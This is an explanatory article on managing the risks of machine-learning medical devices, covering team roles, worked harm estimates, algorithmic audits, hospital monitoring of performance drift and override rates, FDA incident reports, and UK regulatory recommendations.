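- usability engineering, including how users may misinterpret an output
- the clinical workflow, and whether the device's results are relevant to it

Four of these six kinds of expertise are technical. The clinical one calls for knowledge of the workflow but not explicitly for a practising clinician, so a manufacturer could perhaps satisfy it with a product manager who once worked as a nurse.

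The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, recommends more broadly that manufacturers should understand a device's intended use well and draw on multidisciplinary expertise throughout its life. This is the first principle in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The American, British and Canadian regulators had also put such expertise first in an earlier list, MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. Another IMDRF principle is that manufacturers should assess the combined performance of the device and its users, which no profession can do well alone.

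None of these texts specifies who leads the team, whose objection can stop a release, or how much of a clinician's time is enough, and none prohibits one person from filling several roles. ISO 14971 requires top management to provide adequate resources and assign competent people, but the final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2 has no further guidance on these duties for machine learning. Some of this freedom is sensible, because a company of six people can't organise itself like a multinational. But a company can meet the wording of most of these recommendations by listing a clinician as a team member and asking for her opinion once.

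### What each profession knows

Data scientists know what the data contain and what they lack. They can tell that a training set includes few children, that the model makes more errors in one subgroup, or that this month's images have drifted from last year's. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker et al., 2022) gives an example with brain scans from four sites. Before correction, the images differed most between sites. If one site had supplied most of the patients with a disease, a model could have learned to recognise that site's scans instead of the disease. A doctor looking at the scans one at a time would be unlikely to suspect this.

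Clinicians know what the data mean for patients. Liu and colleagues also describe a model that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC was 0.94 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on the rest. A chest drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so the model did best on patients doctors had already diagnosed. A chest physician might well think to separate the X-rays by whether they show a drain, but a data scientist has no particular reason to do so.

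Clinicians also know how severe an error would be. Steroid cream is used for non-infectious skin lesions but often makes infected ones worse, so mistaking an infected lesion for a non-infectious one may do more harm than the reverse. Clinicians also know which errors a colleague could notice. An emergency doctor who has pressed on a patient's wrist knows where it hurts and may find a fracture that the software missed. A radiologist reading the same image from a list the next morning may have only a one-line request for context.

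Software engineers know how a failure in one part of a system affects the rest. If a connection times out, for instance, the screen may show an empty result that a tired doctor takes to mean "no fracture". IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for manufacturers, lists several such risks, including incompatible systems, poor control of software versions, and changes to another company's general-purpose model inside the device. Engineers also know how to verify that a protective feature works, which is harder than confirming that it is installed.

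Usability engineers know how to find out what people do with an interface, which is useful even for decisions that look purely technical. BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) notes in a footnote that a data scientist may want the technical details of how a system works, while an end user may care more about how predictable it is. A data scientist who designs an explanation without testing it on users could easily describe the technical details when users want to know how predictable the system is.

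The regulatory lead, who deals with the authorities for the manufacturer, knows which claims the evidence supports and which changes need another review. Liu and colleagues point out that regulators may need to reconsider a device after a substantial change to its model, infrastructure or intended use. When the model performs poorly for a subgroup, a data scientist may want to retrain it on more varied patients. The regulatory lead can warn the team early if that fix will take months, so that the team can protect patients in the meantime.

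Finally, a manager with authority over money and release dates has to accept the residual risk for the manufacturer. That manager is often under pressure to start selling, so the team should pass on any dissenting opinions along with the results. The manager's acceptance does not extend to decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure, which are outside the scope of ISO 14971. ISO notes that some of these decisions can be settled only by a qualified practitioner who knows the patient's condition, or by the patient's own opinion.

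### Who leads at each stage

The next table divides the work at each of the eight life-cycle stages in IMDRF's draft. IMDRF does not assign the stages to professions, so this is only one workable division. "Must agree" means that the manager has to answer any written objection from that person before work continues.

| Stage | Who leads | Who must agree | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Clinician | Data scientist, usability engineer, regulatory lead | Intended use, foreseeable misuse, criteria for performance and acceptable risk |
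| Data collection and management | Data scientist | Clinician | Where the data came from, known gaps, labelling instructions |
| Model building and tuning | Data scientist | Clinician, software engineer | Model version, decision threshold and the reason for it |
| Verification and validation | Software engineer for the software, usability engineer for tests with users | Data scientist, clinician, regulatory lead | Error rates by subgroup, catch rate, wrongful override rate, the manager's decision on residual risk |
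| Deployment | Software engineer | Clinicians and IT staff at the hospital | Settings, software version, tests at the site |
| Operations and monitoring | Data scientist | Clinician, regulatory lead | Results over time, complaints, action taken |
| Real-world performance evaluation | Clinician | Data scientist, usability engineer | Revised estimate of harm, the manager's decision to continue or stop |
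| Sunsetting (withdrawing the device) | Regulatory lead | Clinician, software engineer | Withdrawal date, what users should do instead |

A clinician should lead the planning because the main choices at that stage concern patient care. Suppose a company is planning software to find fractures on X-rays. Its risks depend on who will use it and when. If emergency doctors will use it at night, it must work on X-rays taken in a hurry, and they may send home a patient whose fracture it missed. If radiologists will use it the next morning, they may be better at catching its errors, but the patient may already have left. The data scientist must still agree to the plan, since the company may have no data from night shifts.

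During data collection, clinicians decide what counts as a fracture. They may have to rule on a healed break, or on a faint line that could be a blood vessel. The data scientist writes these rulings into the labelling instructions and measures how often two clinicians who follow them agree. Under IMDRF's principles, manufacturers should document why they chose a reference standard (the "right answer" they compare the device with) and understand its limitations. NSF notes that ISO/TS 24971-2 mentions measures of how reliable such labels are but does not develop them, so the team has to choose its own.

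When the team tunes the model, the clinician should choose the decision threshold, using the data scientist's figures for missed fractures and false alarms. If the data scientist chooses the threshold with the highest accuracy, the company has made a clinical judgement about how to weigh those two errors without realising it.

Someone other than the model's developers should choose the difficult cases for validation. A clinician who advised on the design could also be attached to it, so the company may want a second clinician who has not worked on the product. The manager then receives the estimates, the results and any objections, and records a decision. The record should explain which evidence persuaded the manager and what remained in doubt, because a later reader will learn little from a signature alone.

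Deployment involves people the manufacturer does not employ. The software engineer can check that the device receives images and returns results, but only the hospital's staff can say whether a result appears before the doctor sends the patient home.

Manufacturers should plan the later stages of risk management before they sell a device. In NSF's reading of ISO/TS 24971-2, if performance after sale matters for safety, the risk management plan should define what will trigger retraining, when to return to an earlier version, and how often to check for drift. Manufacturers should also, on this reading, track the versions of the device, the model and both sets of data. A data scientist can calculate the smallest fall in sensitivity that monitoring would detect within a month, but a clinician has to decide how large a fall patients can tolerate.

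Requiring agreement at every stage slows the work and takes up clinicians' time, which a small company may struggle to afford. The company could reduce this burden by requiring formal agreement only for the decisions in the last column of the table. It shouldn't wait until the product is finished to ask for clinicians' approval, because changing the intended use or relabelling the data at that point may cost far more than their earlier advice would have.

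### One estimate with five owners

The estimate below shows how the professions depend on one another. It covers missed fractures in a hospital group that uses the fracture software for a year, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Number | Illustrative value | Owner | Where the owner should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs a year | 20,000 | Service manager at the hospital group | Departmental records |
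| Share that show a fracture | 5% | Radiologist | Final diagnoses, including fractures found later |
| Sensitivity of the software | 92% | Data scientist | Tests on separate, representative images |
| Share of misses that users catch | 60% | Usability engineer | Tests in which representative users see the software's real errors |
| Share of uncaught misses that cause lasting harm | 10% | Emergency or orthopaedic doctor | Follow-up studies and case review |

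The radiographs include 1,000 fractures, of which the software misses 80. Users catch 48 of these, leaving 32, and 10% of the 32 cause lasting harm:

20,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.92) × (1 − 0.60) × 0.10 = 3.2 patients harmed a year

If users catch only 30% of the misses, 56 get through and the estimate rises to 5.6 patients. To bring it back to 3.2, the data scientist would have to raise the software's sensitivity from 92% to about 95.4%, removing more than two in five of its misses. The catch rate, which the usability engineer provides, can therefore matter as much as the model's performance, but data scientists have often measured sensitivity on hundreds of cases before anyone has tested how many misses users catch.

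Every owner should also give a range for their number. If the data scientist tested the software on 200 fractures and it found 184, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 87% to 95%. With the other numbers fixed, the estimate of harm could be anywhere from about two to five patients a year. If the limit for acceptable harm is four patients a year, the manufacturer needs a larger test before it can say the software meets the limit.

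The owners can't just submit their numbers separately, because the numbers may be related. For example, 20 of the 80 misses might be hip fractures that are both hard to see and dangerous to leave untreated.

| | Misses | Share that users catch | Chance of lasting harm if nobody catches the miss | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | 20 | 30% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Other fractures | 60 | 70% | 5% | 0.9 |
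| All fractures | 80 | 60% | 10% | 4.4 |

The averages in the bottom row are the same as before, but 4.4 patients are harmed instead of 3.2, because users are worst at catching the most harmful misses. The usability engineer may not know that hip fractures are especially dangerous, and the doctor may not know that users tend to overlook them, so they have to share what they know to find the error. If users instead catch the dangerous misses more often than the trivial ones, multiplying the averages overstates the harm.

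The estimate also leaves out false alarms. If the software flags 8% of the 19,000 radiographs without fractures, it raises 1,520 false alarms a year. A doctor has to judge how much harm unnecessary splints and scans do, and the usability engineer has to measure how many false alarms users dismiss.

An estimate like this helps the team predict the effect of a change. If drift reduced the software's sensitivity from 92% to 89%, it would miss 110 cases a year instead of 80. If users caught 60% of the misses, about 1.2 more patients a year would suffer lasting harm. The clinician and the data scientist could use this calculation to agree on a trigger for retraining or withdrawing the software.

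### The medical algorithmic audit

Multiplying average rates can hide a group of patients on whom the device fails badly. Liu and colleagues propose an audit to find such groups, with separate tasks for developers, who can change the model, and users, who can change the circumstances in which it works. The audit adapts a general framework by Raji and colleagues and has five steps.

In the scoping step, the auditors define what the system is for and what effect it should have. The developer supplies the intended use. The users check whether that use suits their patients and say what they hope to gain, such as faster surgery for a broken hip.

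The auditors then map the system and the clinical task around it. Developers describe known weaknesses and how data enter the model. Users describe what happens to the patient before and after the output, which groups of patients may be unusual, and where staff might notice an error.

Next they collect documents and data, including earlier test results and a datasheet that describes who is in each dataset. Access to the complete training data is a low priority, because errors on training data often have little to do with errors in practice. Users rarely get to inspect the model's code, but they can learn nearly as much if the developer lets them submit new cases and see the outputs.

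During testing, the auditors read through the errors, looking for common features. They compare performance across subgroups, including some that clinicians choose because they suspect problems there. They may also deliberately change the inputs, for example by moving a side marker on an X-ray, to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

In the last step, the auditors compare the results with the intended use and decide what to do. Developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. Users can add checks, stop using the system for some patients or withdraw it entirely. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers and users could agree in advance on a minimum performance below which the system is withdrawn immediately, so that they don't have to debate the decision during an emergency.

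Liu and colleagues illustrate the audit with software that detects hip fractures, which had an overall error rate of 2.5%. When the auditor looked through the errors, images of abnormal bones and joints seemed unusually common, including cases of Paget's disease, which deforms bone. Nobody had labelled these cases in advance, so the audit required an extra round of labelling. The error rate among them was 50%. If one patient in 50 had such abnormalities (an invented figure), these patients would account for 40% of all the software's errors. The auditor needed clinical knowledge to recognise what the images had in common, and then data to measure the software's error rate on them. Liu and colleagues caution that subgroup results of this kind are a reason for a larger test and are not conclusive.

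One possible remedy was to exclude patients with deformed hips from the intended use. The software would then make fewer errors, but these patients would lose whatever benefit it offers. Liu and colleagues worry that such exclusions could create two tiers of care. Exclusion also works only if someone can identify these patients before the software analyses their images.

### Ranking the failures

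The auditors decide what to investigate first by using failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a process can fail. They score each failure on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how well existing safeguards would detect it in time. They then combine the scores, usually by multiplying them, into a risk priority number.

Users and clinicians can best judge how severe a failure is, while developers and users both have evidence about how often it occurs. The hip fracture audit rated severity from 1 (no injury and no treatment needed) to 4 (a failure that could injure or kill), and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day).

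The number ranks failures but doesn't measure risk. A fatal error that happens once in six months scores 4 × 1, and a harmless one that happens several times a day scores 1 × 4, so they tie. The second error happens hundreds of times as often, yet its occurrence score is only four times as high. Liu and colleagues warn against using the number to measure safety or to set a cut-off for acceptable risk, so a manufacturer still needs an estimate of harm like the one for the fracture software.

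The hip fracture audit left out the detection score because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures in the existing workflow. Every failure would have had much the same score, so including it would hardly have changed the ranking. But the difficulty of detection may be the most important result for the team, because if staff can't easily detect most failures, the manufacturer shouldn't make their checks the main safeguard.

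Another gap in failure analysis is that it deals only with single faults, so it does not satisfy ISO 14971 by itself, according to Greenlight Guru's *ISO 14971:2019 & TR 24971 Explained*, a software vendor's summary. A patient may come to harm because an image was slightly blurred, the software was slightly less accurate on that scanner and the doctor was in a hurry, even though none of these would have been enough alone. Software can also produce a harmful output while working exactly as its developers designed it.

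### Clinicians consulted late

Advice to form multidisciplinary teams is much more common than evidence about how they perform. IMDRF states its principle without citing evidence. Baird, discussing AAMI's guidance in TechNation, gave a reason for including an annex on personnel qualifications. He had noticed in the machine-learning literature that systems often failed because developers had data but lacked knowledge, and so made logical but wrong assumptions about how people would use the product. This is an expert's impression, not a count of failures, so it can't show how often a clinician would have prevented one.

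One author, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, carried out the hip fracture audit. She has a medical degree and works at a machine learning institute, so she combined skills that most teams have to find in different people. Her audit therefore doesn't show whether a radiologist and a data scientist who barely understand each other would have found what she did. Liu and colleagues leave open who should conduct such audits and note that few people have training in all the skills required. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging practice appoint a radiologist who can do regular audits.

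Companies could study their own teams fairly cheaply. They could give several teams a description of the same device, whose failures are already known, and let only some of the teams consult a clinician from the start. The organisers would then count how many of the known failures each team predicted, and should also count the predicted failures that were wrong, since a team can predict more failures just by writing a longer list.

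### Labels made with the device's help

Clinicians often label the data as well as judge the result. IMDRF recommends drawing on their expertise to label data, choose the features a model uses and spot bias. But labelling is slow and expensive, so a company may want to speed it up by asking clinicians to correct the model's answers. Automation bias then affects the labels as well as the clinicians' judgement of the result.

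Suppose the fracture software finds 920 of 1,000 fractures, and the clinicians who label the images can see its output. They confirm all 920 and catch 60% of the 80 misses. The labels then record only 968 fractures, so the software's measured sensitivity is 920 out of 968, or 95.0%, instead of the true 92%. If the clinicians catch only 30% of the misses, the labels record 944 fractures and the measured sensitivity is 97.5%. Measured sensitivity rises as clinicians catch fewer of the software's misses. A data scientist who sees only the labels can't detect this, and a version retrained on them learns to repeat the same misses.

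Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* how much conclusions can depend on labels. They asked 51 secondary-school students to judge 50 X-rays for knee osteoarthritis, with and without a model's help. The model was trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. Its help raised the students' accuracy against those labels from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant improvement.

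One radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays again without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. They classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the model's help, but the increase was not statistically significant. The model may still have helped about as much as before, because the odds ratios were similar (1.23 and 1.16) and the second comparison used far fewer images. The students also had no medical training, so the study provides little evidence about how much a model helps clinicians. However, the team would have drawn a different conclusion if it had used only one set of labels.

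The new labels were not necessarily better. Before discussing the cases, the three readers agreed only modestly even on whether osteoarthritis was present, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They also gave somewhat higher grades than the original readers, so the two panels may simply have used different thresholds.

The safest course for a manufacturer is to have clinicians label the test images without seeing the device's output. Where possible, the team should also use evidence that doesn't depend on reading the same image, such as a later CT scan that confirms a fracture. Labelling with the model's help is easier to justify for training images, because a test on independently labelled images can reveal any resulting errors in the model. The data scientist should record which labels clinicians made with its help, and clinicians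 should be able to mark a case as uncertain.

### A catch rate that nobody tested

A team can also assume that clinicians will catch errors. In the fracture estimate, the data scientist might enter 60% as a placeholder, expecting the clinician to correct it. The clinician might think it was measured because it appears next to a measured sensitivity. The regulatory lead then copies it into the file, and the manager accepts the risk. Everyone has done what they thought was their task, but nobody has tested the number.

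If the team asked its clinician how often users would notice the software's errors, her answer would not be much better than a placeholder. She helped to design the software and knows its weaknesses, so she may catch errors that an ordinary user would miss. She can say what a colleague could notice in good conditions, but the team would need a test to measure how often that happens.

If a named person is responsible for the catch rate, it is easier to spot that nobody has tested it. The usability engineer would have to enter the date of the test, the number of wrong outputs that users saw and the range of plausible values. If there has been no test, the estimate should use a pessimistic catch rate, perhaps even zero, which gives eight patients harmed a year in the example. A manager who finds that unacceptable then has a reason to pay for the test or ask for a better model.

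The owner also has to keep the catch rate up to date. IMDRF warns that over-reliance, fatigue from constant checking and the loss of clinical knowledge may develop over time, and that tests or early use may not reveal them. A catch rate measured before sale comes from people who are new to the device, so the manufacturer should measure it again after they have used the device for a year.

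## What must the hospital do once the device is in use?

The hospital is usually the only organisation that can compare a device's outputs with the clinicians' decisions and the final diagnoses, because it holds all three. A clinician sees the outputs one patient at a time. The manufacturer knows how the device performed in testing, but may learn little about what happened to a particular hospital's patients afterwards.

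### Noticing that performance has fallen

At the smaller hospital described earlier, about two of the 50 head scans a day show a bleed, and the bleed-detection software misses about six bleeds a month. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about 12 a month. The six or so extra misses, spread across ten radiologists, would be too few for any one of them to notice.

The hospital can detect the fall in sensitivity by counting misses, though not quickly. Suppose it investigates whenever the misses in a month reach 12. If sensitivity hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of months, or once in four years. If sensitivity has dropped to 80%, the count has only a 54% chance of reaching 12 in the first month. With a lower threshold, the hospital would find the problem sooner but carry out more needless investigations.

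Ten such hospitals could do much better by pooling their counts. If they investigated whenever the combined count reached 23 misses in a week, they would detect the same fall within the first week about 85% of the time and have a false alarm about once a year. But pooling can hide a fault that affects only one hospital, such as a new scanner that produces slightly different images. Each hospital therefore has to keep its own count, even if the manufacturer or a national body combines the counts.

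These counts leave out any bleed that the radiologist overlooked too, unless somebody later goes back to the first scan.

### Checking the device before it affects care

The hospital should first run the device silently on its own patients, storing the outputs where clinicians can't see them and comparing them with the radiologists' final reports. At two bleeds a day, the hospital would need about ten weeks to collect 138 bleeds, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 5 percentage points. A six-day trial would include only about 12. If the software found 11, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 62% to nearly 100%, too wide to reliably distinguish a good device from a poor one.

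Testing the device on last year's scans is faster than running it silently on live ones, but it won't show whether the live connection drops some images or whether results arrive after the radiologist has finished reading. A hospital can sensibly do both, using old scans to estimate accuracy and a few weeks of silent running to test the connection.

The hospital can also use its local results to set the threshold, if the manufacturer allows it. Besides the relative harm of misses and false alarms, it has to consider how many alerts its staff can answer. The ward software described earlier flags 14 of the 20 patients in every 1,000 who become critically ill, along with 98 who stay well. Suppose a lower threshold would flag 18 of the 20, along with 182 others, but the outreach team has time to see only 100 flagged patients. If the team picks them without regard to the score, it will see about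 12 or 13 of the critically ill patients at the original threshold and only nine at the lower one. Seeing the patients with the highest scores first would avoid this loss, so the hospital should decide how staff will work through the alerts before it changes the threshold.

One named person has to be accountable for this work. That person should know which version of the device is running, at what threshold and on which patients, and should have the authority to stop it. They also need a deputy to take urgent calls when they are away, because the committee that approved the purchase can't do that. The hospital also needs a complete list of its devices, because it can't act on a recall notice if nobody knows that a department uses the product.

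### Why an override rate can mislead

The override rate is the share of the device's outputs that clinicians change. It is attractive because software can count overrides without anyone having to find out whether the clinician or the device was right, but for the same reason a hospital can learn very little about safety from it. The table shows three invented departments, each with 10,000 yes-or-no outputs and an override rate of 4.4%.

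| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Wrong final decisions | Wrong outputs expected in an audit of 200 accepted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians catch half the errors | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 | 5 |
| Clinicians override at random | 500 | 22 | 418 | 896 | 10 |
| The device has become worse, and clinicians catch 26% of its errors | 1,000 | 260 | 180 | 920 | 15 |

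The second and third departments make about twice as many wrong decisions as the first, but a manager who looked only at the override rate would think all three performed equally well. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. A fall may mean that the device has improved or that staff have stopped checking it.

The hospital can learn more by having a specialist review a random sample of the outputs that clinicians accepted. The last column shows roughly what an audit of 200 outputs would find. At five minutes per output, the audit would take about 17 hours, so a hospital might do one every few months. It would clearly show a problem in the third department, but with so few errors, it could easily fail to distinguish the first department from the second. To distinguish them, the hospital would also have to review the overridden outputs and count how many had been right.

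Clinicians also dismiss alerts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A nurse may close a correct sepsis alert because the patient is already receiving antibiotics. If clinicians can record on the screen whether they disagree with the alert or have already acted on it, the hospital can count the two reasons separately. With more than two or three choices, busy staff would probably pick whichever was listed first.

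### Tracking outcomes and subgroups

Outcomes can also misrepresent a device's accuracy when its output changes the patient's treatment. The ward software raises 112 alerts per 1,000 patients, and 14 of these patients would become critically ill without help. If prompt treatment prevents this in five of them, only nine of the 112 become critically ill, so the staff's good response makes the positive predictive value appear to be 8% instead of 12.5%. The software also missed six patients, so its sensitivity appears to be 60% instead of 70%. A manufacturer that retrained the model on these records would train it to classify the five successfully treated patients as having been in no danger.

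The hospital therefore needs to record what staff did after each alert, so that an analyst can look separately at patients whose treatment didn't change. This only partly solves the problem, because nobody knows which of the other patients would have become ill without the change. Devices that read images are easier to assess, because a bleed stays visible on the stored scan after treatment starts.

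Performance in a subgroup takes longer to measure because there are fewer cases. If one bleed in ten is a thin bleed along the inside of the skull, the hospital will see about 73 of these a year. If the software finds 70% of them, the hospital can estimate that figure to within about 10 percentage points from a year's results, but a month has too few cases for a useful estimate. Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, at least one will look abnormal in 64% of reviews, even if nothing is wrong. The hospital should therefore choose a few groups in advance.

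### Controlling updates and deciding when to stop

An update can make the hospital's local test results out of date. The accountable person should find out what has changed and test the new version on a stored set of local cases before it goes live. This takes less work than the original test. If the old and new versions of the bleed-detection software agree on 1,940 of 2,000 stored scans, radiologists need to review only the other 60 to compare the versions. If the new version is right on 40 of these, it is more accurate overall but wrong on 20 scans that the old version read correctly. If most of those 20 show the same kind of bleed, the radiologists need to know before they start using the new version.

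The hospital also has to treat changes to its own equipment and procedures as possible updates to the device. A new scanner, a different laboratory method or a new way of entering blood pressure can alter the device's inputs even though the software stays the same. The list of devices is useful here too, because someone in the IT department may make such a change without knowing that it affects a device.

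Some faults, such as results appearing under the wrong patient's name, justify stopping the device immediately. A gradual fall in performance is harder to judge, because stopping also removes whatever benefit the device still provides. If the bleeding software's sensitivity dropped to 70% but radiologists still read every scan within the hour, it would still bring most bleeds to the front of the queue. If radiologists had started giving unflagged scans only a quick look, leaving it on could be dangerous. The hospital should therefore write down the performance level at which it will stop using the device, and why. It should set an equally clear condition for restarting, or staff may switch the device back on as soon as the queue grows.

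### What incident reports show

Incident reports can draw attention to faults that a single hospital would take years to find, but they can't measure how safe a device is. The 489 reports to the FDA mentioned earlier concern only 36 of the 691 devices, and the lack of reports on the rest doesn't show that they were safe. Manufacturers recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39%) and 26 of the other 655 (4%). The devices with reports could have been recalled more often because they were more dangerous, or because they had more users and so more chances for somebody to find and report a fault.

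Researchers examined 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021, confirmed that each device used machine learning, and classified the main cause of each event. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a scan that stopped halfway or an image spoiled by artefacts, were the main cause of 82% of events. Errors by the algorithm were the main cause of only 25 events, or 9%.

Staff notice a scan that stops halfway far more easily than a missed cancer, so the 266 events may understate how often algorithms cause harm. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the events, so the percentages describe that product more than they describe machine-learning devices in general. Of the 43 events that harmed someone, 23 involved additional exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan.

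The researchers also separated faults in the device from problems in how people used it.

| | Events | Events that harmed someone |
|---|---|---|
| Device problems | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Use problems | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Part of this difference may come from the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause serious harm even if it hurt nobody, but a harmless user mistake will usually go unreported because it involves no malfunction. If 57 more harmless use problems had gone unreported, the true share involving harm would be the same for both kinds of problem.

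Several of the harmful events involved settings that a hospital could have checked. In one, seven patients received more radiation than intended because a calibration curve in the radiotherapy planning software was defined incorrectly. In another, an ultrasound user had replaced the manufacturer's imaging settings, and the scan did not show a leaking heart valve in a patient who later died. Nobody knows how much the resulting delay in treatment contributed to the death.

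Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports. Hospitals and other care facilities submitted 11 in almost seven years, although most of the patients were there. Some of the manufacturers' reports presumably began with a complaint from a hospital, but hospitals still seem to submit reports rarely themselves.

### The TruDi investigation

Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its then owner, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong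 information about where the instruments were inside the patient's head. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the TruDi system or its AI and any alleged injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them independently.

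The increase, to roughly nine times as many reports a year, is large enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't establish the cause. The reports don't include the number of operations, and if surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt more reports. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points chosen by the surgeon. A wrong instrument position could come from that software, from the tracking equipment, or from a poor match between the patient's head and the scan.

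A hospital that used such a system could investigate some of this. It knows how many operations its surgeons did with each software version, so it can calculate a rate for each. It can also require surgeons to touch a known landmark with the instrument at the start of the operation and again later, and record how far off the display is. If the error grew after an update, the hospital would have reason to stop using the system even before anyone had proved the cause.

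Reuters also describes research by Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale universities on 60 AI devices linked to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, which Reuters puts at about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Hospitals that adopt a device soon after its launch therefore have good reason to audit it more often in the first year.

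### Clinical safety officers in England

In England, two NHS standards for health IT formally cover this work. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes a system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys and uses it. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Software that is also a medical device can come under both these standards and medical device law.

Each standard requires the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. The organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how it controls each risk, and writes a safety case arguing that the system is safe enough for its purpose. It must review both when the system changes or an incident reveals something new.

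The hospital's officer should start from the manufacturer's log but shouldn't assume that its controls work locally. For the bleeding software, the log might list "missed bleed waits at the bottom of the queue" as a hazard, controlled by having a radiologist read every unflagged scan within an hour. If the hospital has one radiologist on call at weekends and some scans wait four hours, that control fails from Friday evening to Monday morning. The officer would have to restrict the software to weekdays or find another control, such as asking emergency doctors to phone about patients who worry them.

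This arrangement gives two named clinicians, one at the manufacturer and one at the hospital, a reason to share information. But the standards were written for health IT in general and don't specify how large a fall in a model's sensitivity is acceptable or how many accepted outputs to audit. An officer responsible for dozens of systems may have little time to decide these things. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so hospitals should confirm which versions are in force.

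### The National Commission's recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA, its remit covered devices, accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern their use of AI. A central idea is that manufacturers, care providers, health professionals, regulators and policymakers share responsibility for safe use.

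The recommendation on contracts matters most here because sharing responsibility can leave everyone thinking that somebody else is doing the work. According to Mondaq, recommendation 28 is that manufacturers and healthcare providers should allocate their responsibilities clearly in contracts, including who will deliver the required risk controls. For the bleeding software, the contract could require the manufacturer to give notice of every update and hand over the stored outputs, and the hospital to read unflagged scans within an hour. It should also let the hospital suspend the software without a financial penalty. It is much better for the hospital to discover that it can't meet the one-hour limit while negotiating the contract than after a patient has waited four hours.

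Under recommendation 30, the UK's health departments should define what it means for an organisation to be ready for AI, and under recommendation 33, providers should equip their staff to use it. Hospitals may be able to start from the AI Readiness Assurance Framework and checklist drafted by an NHS project, which tested them in workshops and set out to validate them through a national survey and interviews with health and social care providers. A checklist can't easily show whether the person a hospital has named as accountable has the time to do the job.

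The Commission also proposes more regular reporting on how devices perform and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, according to HTN. Its staged authorisation would let hospitals that can show they are ready use a new device under extra risk controls while the manufacturer gathers evidence for full authorisation. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes an "L plate" system in which health professionals would try new models under close supervision. This seems sensible as long as supervision includes counting the errors, because asking clinicians to watch the outputs carefully will not catch faults that no individual clinician can see.

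In the same article, MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, explains that AI products differ from older devices because "they learn, they adapt, they drift". Even a product that doesn't learn during use can drift, so a hospital needs to monitor its devices between updates as well as after them.

techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had asked the regulator to define what it expects on drift, improper use and the point at which somebody should escalate a problem. Clear national expectations would help hospitals too, since each one currently has to choose and defend its own limits.

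On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance doesn't change the law by itself. The law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists what should come next:

- by December 2026, draft guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer defines in advance which changes it may make to a device
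- by spring 2027, a detailed implementation plan that says who will do what and when
- an AI Readiness Toolbox from the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England
- a working group of regulators and health bodies to clarify the responsibilities of manufacturers, providers and professionals

MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate new AI devices. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after sale and managing them safely, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

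The change control plans could increase the hospital's work. If manufacturers can release agreed changes without returning to the regulator each time, updates may become more frequent, and the hospital will need to test each one locally. For now, hospitals have a clear direction but no new duties. A hospital that waits for the implementation plan before it starts counting errors could go many months without knowing how its devices perform.

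### How US guidance compares

The guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI covers many of the same points. It recommends that US hospitals set up formal AI governance that includes people with suitable expertise, find out how the vendor tested each tool and, where possible, check that it works on patients like their own. Hospitals should then monitor each tool in proportion to its risk, paying closer attention to tools that influence clinical decisions, and tell the vendor about problems.

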